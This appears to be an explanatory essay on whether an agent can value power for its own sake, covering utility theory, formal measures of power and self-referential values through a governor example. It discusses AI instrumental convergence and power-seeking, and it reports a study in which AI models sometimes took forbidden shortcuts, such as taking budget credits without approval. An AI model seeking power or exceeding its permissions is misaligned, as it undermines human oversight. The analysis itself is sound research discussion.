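# Can an agent value its own power for its own sake and still value other things?

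## What does it mean to value power for its own sake, and to do so coherently?

Suppose a governor wants the residents of her province to do well and also wants to hold power. She wants power partly because being in office lets her open clinics, but she would want the office even if it did nothing for anybody. Decision theorists would say that the residents' welfare and her own power are both *terminal values* for her, meaning that she wants them for their own sake. A colleague who wanted office only for the sake of the clinics would place an *instrumental value* on it, the worth a thing has because of what it leads to. An agent here can be a person, an organisation or a machine, as long as it weighs options and acts on the result.

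Most writing about power treats it as a means, and the governor's case raises two doubts. The first is that power for its own sake is an empty aim, because power is always power to do something. The second is that this aim will displace the agent's other aims. Whether either doubt is justified depends on what it means to value something for its own sake, and on what coherence requires of an agent that does.

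### Means and ends

*Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives fun and delicious food as examples of things people care about for their own sake, and plastic as an example of something they make only because it is useful. Ordinary language blurs this distinction because people "want" both the cure and the medicine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, proposed a small formal model to keep the two kinds of wanting apart.

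The model of Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, has four parts: a list of possible outcomes, a list of actions, a utility function that gives each outcome a number, and a probability function that gives the chance of each outcome under each action. Suppose your sister has pneumonia. The outcome in which she lives has utility 1 and the outcome in which she dies has utility 0. With penicillin she has a 0.9 chance of living, and without it 0.3. The expected utility of an action is the utility of each outcome times its probability given that action, summed over the outcomes:

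EU(action) = Σ U(outcome) × P(outcome | action)

Giving penicillin therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3, so the agent gives it. The agent assigns utilities to outcomes, then weights them by their probabilities to get the expected utility of each action. Penicillin isn't in the utility function, so it has value only through its effect on those probabilities. If the agent came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, it would stop valuing penicillin even though its utility function hadn't changed.

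In this bare version, actions lead straight to outcomes, so there are no separate instrumental values. Instrumental values appear when the model includes chains of causes. If B reliably leads to C, an agent that wants C can save effort by aiming at B. Yudkowsky regards this as a computational shortcut, which the agent should drop wherever B stops leading to C. For example, someone about to drive to the supermarket for chocolate cancels the trip when they hear that an earthquake has destroyed the stock.

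The same test separates the governor from her colleague. Suppose the residents' welfare, on a scale from 0 to 10, will be 10 if the incumbent stays and 5 if a rival takes over. The incumbent can retire and let the rival take over, or campaign, which gives an 80 per cent chance of staying but lowers welfare by 1 point whoever wins. For someone who cares only about welfare, campaigning scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 − 1 = 8, against 5 for retiring. If the rival would govern equally well, campaigning scores 9 and retiring 10. An incumbent who also values being in office as much as 2 points of welfare adds 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to the score for campaigning in both cases, and so would campaign even against an equally good rival.

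| What the incumbent values | Rival would govern worse | Rival would govern equally well |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare only | campaign 8, retire 5 | campaign 9, retire 10 |
| Welfare, and office at 2 points | campaign 9.6, retire 5 | campaign 10.6, retire 10 |

Both incumbents run against the bad rival. When the rival is good, the colleague retires because holding office no longer helps the residents. The governor still runs, even though this lowers the residents' welfare by one point and she sincerely minds that loss. She no longer has an instrumental reason to want office, so she runs only because she values office for its own sake.

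Every choice is an exercise of power, but it does not follow that every agent values power for its own sake. Yudkowsky answers a similar argument, in which a philosopher claims that all people are selfish. Asked about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher replies that she must have valued the feeling of importance she attached to the decision. Yudkowsky thinks this reply confuses utility with expected utility, because it shifts from the outcomes the mother is trying to bring about to a feature of her decision. The argument about power has the same flaw, because an agent has to use some power to act, whether or not power is among the things it acts for.

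### Why so many agents would want power as a means

An agent can pursue power very hard without valuing it for its own sake. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes three hypothetical AI systems: one calculates digits of pi, one fills the universe with diamond and one keeps its own reward button pressed. All three have a use for factories, which can make computers, diamonds or walls around the button. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that certain means, including power, serve a very wide range of goals, so agents with quite different goals will tend to want them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves a version of it. If one option leaves open every prospect that another does, plus some more, taking it can never lower the best expected utility the agent can reach, and may raise it. An agent with randomly chosen goals is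 therefore more likely than not to take the wider option, and is almost certain to take it if the range widens in every direction.

How much follows from this is in dispute. Tarsney argues that real options are seldom nested so neatly, since most choices make some outcomes possible and rule out others. He also proves that no complete ranking of options by power could predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. Two agents may choose differently because one finds nearly everything acceptable and wants the power to prevent a few disasters, while the other finds nearly everything unacceptable and wants the power to bring about a few rare successes. Tarsney expects the idea to predict more where an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, also assumes randomly chosen desires, and finds biases towards certain kinds of choices, such as those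 that leave less to chance.

The sharper criticism is that a thing's usefulness for one goal does not show that an agent with several goals will pursue it at the expense of the others. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that money would help with many of his goals but denies that he would therefore rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The criticism seems right, and it applies to the governor, whose concern for the residents may restrain what she does for power. Whether it does depends on how much she cares about each.

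Some evidence from current AI systems bears on a narrower point. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade, such as taking credits from another team's budget without approval. They recorded shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of them. The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the official route could not succeed, as one would expect if the models treated the shortcuts as means. But the researchers classified only the action, without establishing why the model took it, and the tasks were too small to show how an agent would act if it could gain great power.

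### What a utility function requires

The governor's example assumed that her wants come as numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to get the numbers from preferences alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with holidays. Suppose you like Cardiff best, Amsterdam least, and Bangkok somewhere in between. Bangkok's place on your scale depends on which lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam you would find exactly as good as Bangkok. If it is one with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok lies three-quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff can have utilities 0, 3/4 and 1, or equally 1, 4 and 5, because the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. The governor's 2 points for power therefore mean that she is indifferent between being in office and an extra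 2 points of welfare for the residents. They don't measure an absolute amount by which she values power.

The method works for any agent whose preferences satisfy four conditions, the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A.
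- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to the agent as B.
- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, it still does so after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a chance of some third thing.

An agent meets all four if and only if its ranking of options matches their ranking by the expected value of some utility function. Such an agent has *consistent preferences*.

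All four axioms are open to dispute. The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent who violates it will trade A for B and B for C, then pay to swap C for A, ending up with what it started with and less money. Completeness is harder to defend. The Encyclopedia questions whether an agent must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, and the governor has to make a comparison of that sort whenever office and welfare conflict. Continuity excludes a governor who would not accept even a tiny risk to her office, however much the residents would gain. Many people violate independence in a well-known pair of gambles devised by the economist Maurice Allais, and do not feel foolish afterwards.

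But all four conditions concern the pattern of an agent's preferences. They place no limit on what the preferences are about. As Tarsney points out, maximising expected utility is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. The governor's values fit into one line:

U = welfare + 2 × office

where "office" is 1 if she holds it and 0 if she does not. The second part is a *power term*, the part of a utility function that depends on the agent's own power, and the 2 is its *weight*. Any other pair of goals could go into a function in the same way, given an exchange rate between them. On this test the answer to whether an agent can value power for its own sake and still value other things is a quick yes.

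Utility theory allows an agent to value power for its own sake, but this shows fairly little. One standard complaint against the theory is that it permits too much, because almost any preferences count as coherent if the options are described suitably. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can claim that A offered against B is a different option from A offered against C, and then its preferences are no longer circular. Some philosophers respond by restricting which differences between outcomes an agent may reasonably care about. Someone who takes this view still has to show that "holding power" is a proper feature of an outcome. Others accept the complaint and use the theory to describe what an agent wants without judging whether it is rational. On that view, having a utility function is little evidence of rationality.

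### Two further senses of coherent

In its weakest sense, "coherent" means only that an agent's preferences are consistent at a single moment, given the values it has then. People who doubt that an agent can value power for its own sake and keep caring about anything else are usually worried about what happens later.

*Consistency over time* means that the agent later carries out the plan it now thinks best, unless it learns something new. The classic example of failure is Ulysses, who would most like to hear the sirens freely and then sail home. He foresees that once he hears them he will want to stay, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. This is sensible given what he expects of himself, but it is only his second-best result. The governor could fail in the same way if she plans to build up her authority for four years and then use all of it on a land reform that will lose her the office.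 By the fourth year she has grown fonder of office, so she drops the reform and stays. Her preferences may have satisfied the axioms every day, but she has still failed to carry out her plan. If she had foreseen this, she might have backed a law limiting her own term.

The economist Peter Hammond argued that an agent who maximises expected utility, and revises its beliefs in the standard way, can follow through on whatever plan it judged best at the start. Critics dispute his assumption that a rational agent always chooses by its current preferences, knowing it will do the same later. A simpler limit is that the argument covers only agents whose tastes stay the same, and the governor's may change.

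*Reflective stability* is more demanding still. An agent has it if it would choose to keep its own values when able to rewrite them. Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, gives the example of an agent whose utility function counts only paperclips. It will build only successors with the same utility function, because any other kind would make fewer paperclips. An agent that settles for any option whose expected utility is good enough would also approve of a successor like itself, but it might equally approve of one that always takes the best option, since the results would be good enough too. It could therefore give up its way of choosing the first time it rewrites itself.

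Suppose a treatment would make the governor more ruthless and more powerful by ending her concern for the residents. Omohundro (2008) gave an early statement of the general argument that many changes to a system would be bad from its own perspective. The governor's present concern for the residents gives her a reason to refuse the treatment, but her present love of power gives her a reason to accept it. Even if her values were stable, that would not show they were good. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, observes that agents with different properties may each want to keep the one they have.

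Some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a necessary means to any goal it has. If they are right, the governor could accept the treatment without violating means-end rationality. Whether she would accept it is a separate question, because an agent that ranks its actions by expected utility would judge the treatment, like any other action, by the values it holds when it decides.

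## Can a utility function take power as one of its terms?

A term for holding office is easy to write into the governor's utility function, because anyone can check who the governor is. But a governor who needs a minister's signature for every decision has hardly any power, even though she holds office. If she wants power, her utility function needs a term for power itself, and it is less obvious what that term should measure.

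### Four things called power

People use the word "power" for at least four things. *Resources* are the money, land, energy or equipment that an agent controls. *Option power* is the range of different results the agent could bring about, regardless of what it wants. *Own-goal power* is how well the agent could satisfy its actual values. *Power over other people* is the ability to get them to do what the agent tells them. Tarsney notes that the ordinary concept is ambiguous between option power and own-goal power.

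*Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) draws similar distinctions, although it treats directing other people as one way of controlling resources. The two are worth distinguishing, because a sergeant can command thirty soldiers while owning almost nothing, and a castaway can have a full storehouse but nobody to command.

Their example is the presidency of the United States. A president can move money and direct people more easily than anyone else, and can affect carbon emissions and culture. But someone who wants to play professional baseball, or to stay out of the news, would have a harder time doing so as president. On taking office, this person would gain resources and power over others but lose own-goal power. Their option power would increase in some ways and decrease in others. By contrast, a monk who wants only a life of prayer has few resources, few options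 and no power over others, but can get nearly everything he wants.

An agent's behavior depends on which of these it values. Suppose the legislature proposes a law requiring the governor to open a clinic she was going to open anyway. If she values own-goal power, she loses nothing under the law. If she values option power, she has a reason to fight it, because it removes some of her options. If she values power over other people, she will mainly care who gets to hire the clinic's staff.

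### Two ways to put a number on it

Researchers on artificial agents have proposed several measures of option power. One is *empowerment*, which Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, credit to Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv. In 2005 those three were looking for a quantity that an organism could use from moment to moment to guide itself towards survival. They thought that wanting money, wanting status and keeping one's blood sugar up might have in common that each widens what the organism can do.

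Their idea was to treat an action as a signal sent into the world and the agent's later observation as the signal received. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the most information that the choice of action could carry about what the agent will observe:

Empowerment = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the later state S for someone who does not know the action. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who does. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could spread its choices among its actions.

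Suppose the governor can choose among eight policies, each certain to lead to a different result. If she picked evenly at random, an observer would need three yes-or-no questions to identify the result, so H(S) is 3 bits. An observer who knew her choice would need none, so her empowerment is 3 − 0 = 3 bits. If all eight policies led to the same result, her empowerment would be 0 − 0 = 0 bits. If every policy gave each of the eight results an equal chance, it would be 3 − 3 = 0 bits, because her choice would not change the odds.

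When results are certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable results, so each doubling of that number adds one bit. In the version set out in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014), S is the state of the agent's own sensors, so results that the agent cannot tell apart count as one.

In *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) start from a different idea, that power is the ability to achieve goals in general. They draw a goal at random by giving every possible result a value, work out how well the agent would do if it pursued that goal perfectly, and average over all the goals that could have been drawn. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent with one option gets 0.5 on average. An agent with three options can take the best of three random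 values, which averages 0.75.

The chance that n random values all fall below x is xⁿ, so the best of them averages n/(n + 1). Two options score 0.667 and eight score 0.889. Each new option adds less than the one before, and the score never reaches 1, whereas empowerment can grow without limit.

The full measure, which Turner and his co-authors write in capitals as POWER, also covers choices that unfold over time. It uses a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which the worth of a result is multiplied for each period of delay:

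POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × (V(s, γ) − m)

V(s, γ) is the average, over all goals, of the best discounted total the agent can reach from state s. The formula subtracts m, the average value of a single state, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per period. Waiting reduces POWER. If the agent must wait one period before it can choose among three lasting results, its POWER is (1 − γ) × 0.5 + γ × 0.75. This is higher than the 0.667 it would get from choosing between two lasting results now only if γ is above two-thirds.

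An agent that wanted POWER for its own sake would not always act like one that wanted it as a means. Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent with a randomly drawn goal is more likely to do best by moving to the neighbouring state with less POWER. An agent that valued only the POWER of the next state would move to the one with more.

Neither formula refers to what the agent itself wants. To measure own-goal power instead, one would replace the average over all goals with the agent's own utility function. A monk whose single option is the one he values at 1 then scores 1, although his score averaged over all goals is 0.5. (If own-goal power is itself one of the agent's values, this definition refers back to itself, which is a separate difficulty.)

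### What the agent could have done

Salge and colleagues stress that empowerment depends on the actions an agent could take, and that the agent can calculate it without taking any of them. This creates the main difficulty for a power term, because power concerns what an agent could do, while a utility function ranks what happens.

Two versions of the governor's life could contain exactly the same events. In both, she opens a clinic on the same day, the same patients recover, and she makes the same speech and goes home pleased. In the first version, she could have built a road, a school or a park instead. In the second, a clause in the provincial charter would have blocked anything except the clinic, but she never tried anything else and nobody ever read the clause.

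Let e stand for this sequence of events. Any utility function u that takes only events as its input gives both lives the value u(e), so the governor has to be indifferent between them.

Now let the function take two inputs, the events and the set M of options that were available. The first life is (e, {clinic, road, school, park}) and the second is (e, {clinic}). The inputs differ, so the values may differ too. One such function is:

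U(e, M) = welfare(e) + k × log₂(number of options in M)

Here k is the weight on power. If welfare is 8 in both lives and k is 2, the first life scores 8 + 2 × 2 = 12 and the second scores 8. This governor minds having had no alternative, even though she would never have taken one.

The unread clause is a fact about the province, so the example does not show that power lies outside the facts. A complete description of the world would include the clause, along with every lock, bank balance and standing order, and what the governor could do follows from such facts together with the way the world works. Turner and colleagues work in a setting of this kind. The rules of the environment are fixed, so an agent's POWER depends only on the state it is in, and a programmer could reward an agent for POWER as for any other feature of that state. The difficulty arises for utility functions that depend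 only on what the agent does and what happens to it. It hardly affects resources, since a full treasury is a fact at any moment. It partly affects power over other people, which includes the orders they would have obeyed as well as the orders they did obey, and only the latter are events.

Economists usually give no value to options a person doesn't use. Sen (1987) notes in *Freedom of Choice* that standard theory values a consumer's budget set, which is all the bundles of goods they can afford, by the one bundle they pick. If every other bundle became unavailable, the theory would count the consumer as just as well off. Sen thinks this is reasonable only if having choices has no importance of its own, and that economists have mostly assumed this without arguing for it. He was writing about freedom, but he cites the economist Frank Knight, who held that a person too poor to buy something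 lacks power, not freedom. Sen replies that the name matters little, so what he and others wrote about freedom of choice also applies to option power.

### Ranking sets of options

An agent that cares which options it has must have preferences over sets of options. The standard rule in economics is that a set is as good as its best member. An agent that follows this rule gains nothing by adding a worse set to a better one, and *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) explains that this property defines the rule.

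Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied agents who break this rule. They like a set at least as much as any part of it, and they may like two sets combined more than either one alone. Such an agent chooses as if it were unsure of its own future tastes, provided that an option which adds nothing to one set also adds nothing to any larger set that includes the first. Suppose the governor thinks she is equally likely to want a clinic or a road next year, and that whichever she wants will be worth 1 to her and the other 0. The sets {clinic} and {road} are each worth 0.5 to her now, but {clinic, road} is worth 1 because she will be able to take whichever she turns out to want.

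This gives a mathematical basis for valuing options, but only as a means. The agent in the example wants the larger set because of what it will later pick from it. The same mathematics also fits an agent that wants options for their own sake and rates each set by the number of options in it. For each option, there could be a future taste that values that option at 1 and everything else at 0. The best value a set offers is then 1 under the taste for each option it contains and 0 under the others, so the total across all tastes is the number of options in the set. This agent therefore ranks every set exactly as some agent unsure of its future tastes would. POWER has the same structure, with all possible goals in place of the agent's possible tastes.

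In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini extended the theory in two ways. They gave the agent a richer range of sets to choose from, which makes the collection of possible future tastes essentially unique. They also allowed the agent to prefer fewer options in some circumstances, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast.

Kreps left the agent's tastes in the theory. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, tried to rank sets by the freedom they offer and nothing else. They proposed three axioms:

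- Any two sets with only one option each offer equal freedom.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

Together with transitivity, these harmless-sounding assumptions allow only one ranking of sets, by the number of options. The sets {clinic} and {school} rank equally because neither offers a choice. Adding the road to both shows that {clinic, road} ranks equally with {school, road}. Similarly, {road} and {park} rank equally, so adding the school to both shows that {school, road} ranks equally with {school, park}. By transitivity, {clinic, road} ranks equally with {school, park}, and the same argument works for any two pairs. Larger sets also rank above smaller ones. For example, {clinic, road} ranks above {clinic}, so adding the school to each shows that {clinic, road, school}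 ranks above {clinic, school}. Repeating these steps extends the result to sets of every finite size.

The first axiom makes all options equal when they stand alone, and the third makes an option's contribution independent of what is already in the set, so only the number of options can matter. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this result naive.

Sen objected to the first axiom with an example that Barberà and colleagues quote. One person can only walk home, and another can only hop home on one leg. Each has one option, but it seems absurd to call them equally free. Similar options are also a problem, because a second option almost identical to the first adds little freedom. Both formulas for option power share these faults. When results are certain, empowerment depends only on how many results the agent can reach and tell apart. In the simple cases above, POWER also depends only on the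 number of results, because the random goals treat every result alike. A governor with either measure as her power term would rather choose among eight colours for the clinic's front door than between a clinic and a road.

One remedy is to consult preferences. Using the agent's own preferences brings option power closer to own-goal power. In 1982, Jones and Sugden suggested using the preferences a reasonable person might have in the agent's position, so that an option adds freedom only if some reasonable person would choose it over all the others. But they found that this principle, together with its counterpart for options no reasonable person would choose, conflicts with the axiom that all single-option sets offer equal freedom.

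Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, uses a related conflict to argue that freedom of choice has no value of its own. The options in his example are buying insurance, going without, and getting the same insurance free. Reasonable people may disagree about whether to buy, so being able to buy or go without is better, as freedom, than being forced to buy. Anyone reasonable prefers free insurance to both, so adding those two options to free insurance adds nothing of value. Extra options never make freedom worse, so having all three is at least as good as having the choice between buying and going without. So being forced to take free insurance offers better freedom than being forced to buy it. But neither situation offers any choice, so neither can offer better freedom than the other.

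The philosopher Thomas Hurka would reject the step about inferior options. He holds that someone who chooses one of ten options is also responsible for rejecting the other nine, which someone with only the best option cannot be. Gustafsson replies with the example of an employee whose boss gives her the right to lower her own salary. She has more options than before, but it is hard to believe that the new ones are worth having for their own sake.

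The reply has force if the question is what is good for people. The argument matters less to whether an agent can have a power term, because a utility function does not have to satisfy all of Gustafsson's conditions. An agent that counts options rejects the claim that inferior ones add nothing, and an agent that averages over reasonable tastes rejects the claim that all single-option sets are equal, since it rates free insurance above bought insurance. Either agent can rank every set without contradiction, though no single measure can include everything that people find plausible about freedom.

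### How finely may outcomes be described?

Including the available options in the description of an outcome is open to an objection already raised against utility theory in general, that it lets almost any preferences count as coherent. Suppose the governor chooses a clinic over a road, but chooses the road when a school is also available. She can say that a clinic chosen from two options is a different outcome from a clinic chosen from three. If she is always allowed to say this, a love of power satisfies the axioms trivially.

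The philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other, a limit Gustafsson mentions under the name "individuation by justifiers". The governor may then appeal to the school only if its presence gives her some reason to prefer the road. She has to supply that reason, which might be that the school would take the bus route that the clinic's patients use.

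It is an open question whether unused options pass this test, but a case from Sen suggests that they do. Two people are starving, one because there is no food and the other because she is keeping a religious fast that she could break. Sen thinks the second person is in a better situation overall. Gustafsson points out that what each person could have chosen explains the difference between them, even if we describe it as a difference in what happens, with one starving and the other fasting.

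The case makes it reasonable to care about some unused options, but it does not establish that caring about power in general is reasonable. Someone who regards power purely as a means will say that the fast matters for religious reasons. Under Broome's limit, whether the governor's preferences are coherent also depends on which preferences there are good reasons to have, and no formal test can settle that. Followers of David Hume, who think that no basic preference is irrational in itself, will reject the limit because they think the agent decides which differences matter to it.

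Both sides can defend themselves by fixing the description of the outcomes in advance. The function U(e, M) with k = 2 then rules out some choices. A governor who has it will give up as much as 2 points of welfare to go from two options to four, and as much as 2 points to go from four to eight, whatever those options are. If she gives up 2 points for the first change but refuses to give up 1 for the second, she does not have this function. The axioms lose their content only if she may redescribe the outcomes after every choice. A power term has content once someone has specified which options count and how much each addition is worth.

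### Before or after the coin lands

A utility function also has to rank gambles, and ranking sets from worse to better is not enough for that. The number of options, the number of bits and the average best value all rank a larger set above a smaller one. But they do not all favor the same choice if the governor can either have three options for certain or toss a coin that gives her eight options on heads and one on tails.

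| Measure of power | Three options for certain | Coin toss for eight or one |
|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 3 | 4.5 |
| Bits | 1.58 | 1.5 |
| Average best value | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Of the three governors, only the one who counts options takes the gamble. So saying that an agent values option power is not enough to describe it; we also need to specify the scale.

Each figure for the coin toss is the average of the power the governor would have once chance has settled which set of options is available. Nehring (1999) analysed preferences of this form, in which chance first selects a set of options and the agent then chooses from it, and linked them to a liking for more opportunities in expectation. An agent with such preferences can satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, because it treats the power it ends up with like any other feature of an outcome.

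One can also measure power before the outcomes of chance events are settled. Tarsney identifies an agent's power with the set of lotteries it can choose among. *Neutral freedom and freedom as control* likewise extends the ranking of option sets to agents with imperfect control by having them choose among lotteries. Measuring power before chance events are settled can give a completely different result from measuring it afterward, even in the same situation.

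Suppose the governor has two switches, one that funds a clinic and one that funds a road. A coin toss decides which is which, and she must press one before she learns the result. Measured after the toss, her empowerment is 1 bit, because one switch would fund the clinic and the other the road, however the coin landed. Measured before the toss, it is 0, because both switches give the same even chance of a clinic or a road. If she could learn the result before pressing a switch, she could guarantee either project, and her empowerment would be 1 bit on both measures.

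Measuring before the toss seems closer to what people mean by power, since a choice between two unlabelled switches gives her no control over what the province gets. But valuing power measured this way violates the independence axiom. She has 1 bit when she knows the wiring, whichever it is, so if power is all that differs, she is indifferent between wiring 1 and wiring 2. If each wiring is then mixed with an even chance of wiring 2, independence requires her to be indifferent between the two mixtures. Wiring 2 mixed with itself is still wiring 2, which gives her 1 bit, while wiring 1 mixed with wiring 2 is the coin toss, which gives her 0 bits, so she prefers the first. No assignment of numbers to the two wirings can represent these preferences by expected value.

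She can fix this by describing the outcomes more finely, treating "wiring 1, and she knows it" and "wiring 1, and she does not know it" as separate outcomes with separate values. Redescribing outcomes risks emptying the axioms of content, but this case easily passes Broome's test because it is reasonable to care whether one knows what one's own switches do.

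## Is it circular to value the ability to get what one values?

Own-goal power, unlike option power, depends on what the agent values, so valuing own-goal power creates a loop. Suppose the governor wants the residents to do well and also wants to be in a good position to get what she wants. To work out how good her position is, she has to count everything she wants, including being in a good position. Each time she works out her power, she seems to have to add the value of that power and start again.

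A loop of this kind is not always a problem. The equation x = 1 + x/2 has x on both sides, but it has exactly one solution, x = 2. Starting with a guess of 0 and substituting repeatedly gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, which approaches 2. The equation x = 1 + x has no solution, and the same process gives 1, 2, 3 and so on, which grows without limit. Whether the governor's values make sense therefore depends on which kind of equation they produce.

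### The simplest case

What follows is an original calculation, not a published result. Let r be what the governor gets this year from her other values, such as the residents' welfare. Let W be the total value of her position, meaning the most she can expect to achieve from now on by all her values together. W is then her own-goal power. If she gives it a weight of λ, and discounts next year's value W′ by the factor γ, then

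W = r + λW + γW′

Subtracting λW from both sides and dividing by 1 − λ gives

W = (r + γW′)/(1 − λ)

The right-hand side no longer contains W, so the formula now describes an agent with no power term. Her rewards are all multiplied by 1/(1 − λ), and her discount factor is γ/(1 − λ) instead of γ. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change her choices, because the unit of utility is arbitrary. The power term therefore affects her choices only by raising her discount factor, which makes her more patient.

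This happens because a point of welfare this year raises W by 1, which raises her power by 1, which raises W by a further λ, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − λ). A point of welfare next year gets this boost twice, once next year and again when next year's value counts towards this year's. The further off the welfare is, the more often the boost applies.

The table shows the effect when the discount factor, γ, is 0.9. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is a common measure of how far ahead an agent looks.

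| Weight on own-goal power (λ) | Effective discount factor | Effective horizon | Value of 1 point of welfare every year, forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 years | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0.947 | 19 years | 20 |
| 0.08 | 0.978 | 46 years | 50 |
| 0.1 | 1 | unlimited | no solution |

Suppose the governor can have 1 point of welfare now or 2 points in ten years. With no power term, the later welfare is worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.70 points now, so she takes the 1 point. With λ at 0.05, the later welfare is worth 1.16 points now, so she waits.

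Unlike the governor who runs against an equally good rival to stay in office, this governor gives up welfare now only in order to get more of her other values later, so her love of power can't crowd them out. But it is doubtful whether she has a separate love of power at all. She makes the same choices as a patient official who cares only about welfare, and under utility theory they have the same preferences.

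The equivalence holds only if each extra unit of power adds the same amount to W. If an extra unit instead added 0.05 while her position was weak and almost nothing once it was strong, her effective discount factor would start at 0.947 and fall towards 0.9 as she gained power. She would become less patient, and no single discount factor would describe her.

The equation has a sensible solution only if λ + γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9 and one point of welfare every year, setting λ = 0.1 gives W = 1 + 0.1W + 0.9W, or W = 1 + W, which has no solution. Setting λ = 0.2 gives W = 1 + 0.2W + 0.9W, so W = −10, which is absurd because every year in that future is good.

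If the governor's future is limited to ten years, the sum is finite even at λ = 0.2, and her preferences are consistent. But her effective discount factor is then 1.125, so a point of welfare in the tenth year counts for about 2.9 times as much as a point in the first, and few people would want preferences like that.

### People who care about each other's happiness

Economists met the same problem when they modelled altruism. If Ann is happier when Bob is happy, and Bob is happier when Ann is, then neither one's utility can be calculated without the other's. In *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, Bergstrom (1999) asked when each way of dividing goods among such people determines their utilities.

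Let x₁ and x₂ be what Ann and Bob get from their own consumption, and let each give the other's utility a weight of one half:

u₁ = x₁ + ½u₂ and u₂ = x₂ + ½u₁

If x₁ and x₂ are both 1, the only solution is that both utilities are 2. Other equations can have no solution or more than one, as Ray and Vohra (2020) show in *Games of Love and Hate* with examples from earlier work. If each person's utility is 1 plus the other's, there is no solution. If each person's utility is the square root of the other's, both utilities could be 0 or both could be 1, so the equations don't determine whether the pair are happy or unhappy.

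With a weight of 2 there is a single solution, but it has the wrong signs. Ann's utility is −(x₁ + 2x₂)/3, so she is worse off when either of them consumes more. The economist David Pearce explained the problem by imagining the adjustment step by step. If Ann's consumption falls by 1, her utility falls by 1, so Bob's falls by 2, so hers falls by another 4, and the falls keep growing. The governor's W = −10 likewise solves the equation but has the wrong sign.

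Bergstrom analysed such systems using *dominant-diagonal matrices*. With all the utilities on the left, Ann's equation reads u₁ − ½u₂ = x₁. The system has a dominant diagonal if, with suitable units, the coefficient on a person's own utility is larger in every equation than the sum of the coefficients on everyone else's, ignoring signs. Here 1 is larger than ½, so the system is well behaved.

The governor's equation becomes (1 − λ)W − γW′ = r. Her successive years take the place of the different people, and the diagonal is dominant if 1 − λ is larger than γ, or equivalently if λ + γ is below 1. Her future has no last year, so she has infinitely many equations, which Bergstrom's theory also covers.

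An agent can also avoid the loop altogether. Ray and Vohra describe an approach due to Paul Samuelson, in which each person has a first-level utility that depends only on their own consumption, and a final utility that depends on everybody's first-level utilities. The governor could likewise measure her power by how well she could serve her values other than power, then add that measure to her utility function with some weight. This gives a definite answer whatever the weight, provided that γ is below 1 and rewards have an upper limit. But it changes what she wants, because she would now see some value in a fund for the residents even if she never spent it, which could lead her to hoard.

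### Counting later power directly

The governor's equation refers to the future only through W′, the value of her position next year. One might instead give a separate weight to her position in every future year. Galperti and Strulovici (2017), in *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism*, studied preferences of this form in families, where each generation cares about its own consumption and about the total well-being of every later generation. They note that the generations could also be one person's successive selves. With slightly different symbols, their formula is

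U₀ = u₀ + ρG(U₁) + ρ²G(U₂) + ρ³G(U₃) + …

U₀ is the present generation's well-being, u₀ is the well-being it gets from its own consumption, and U₁, U₂ and so on are the well-being of later generations. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, gives distant generations less weight, and the function G turns later generations' well-being into a benefit for the present one.

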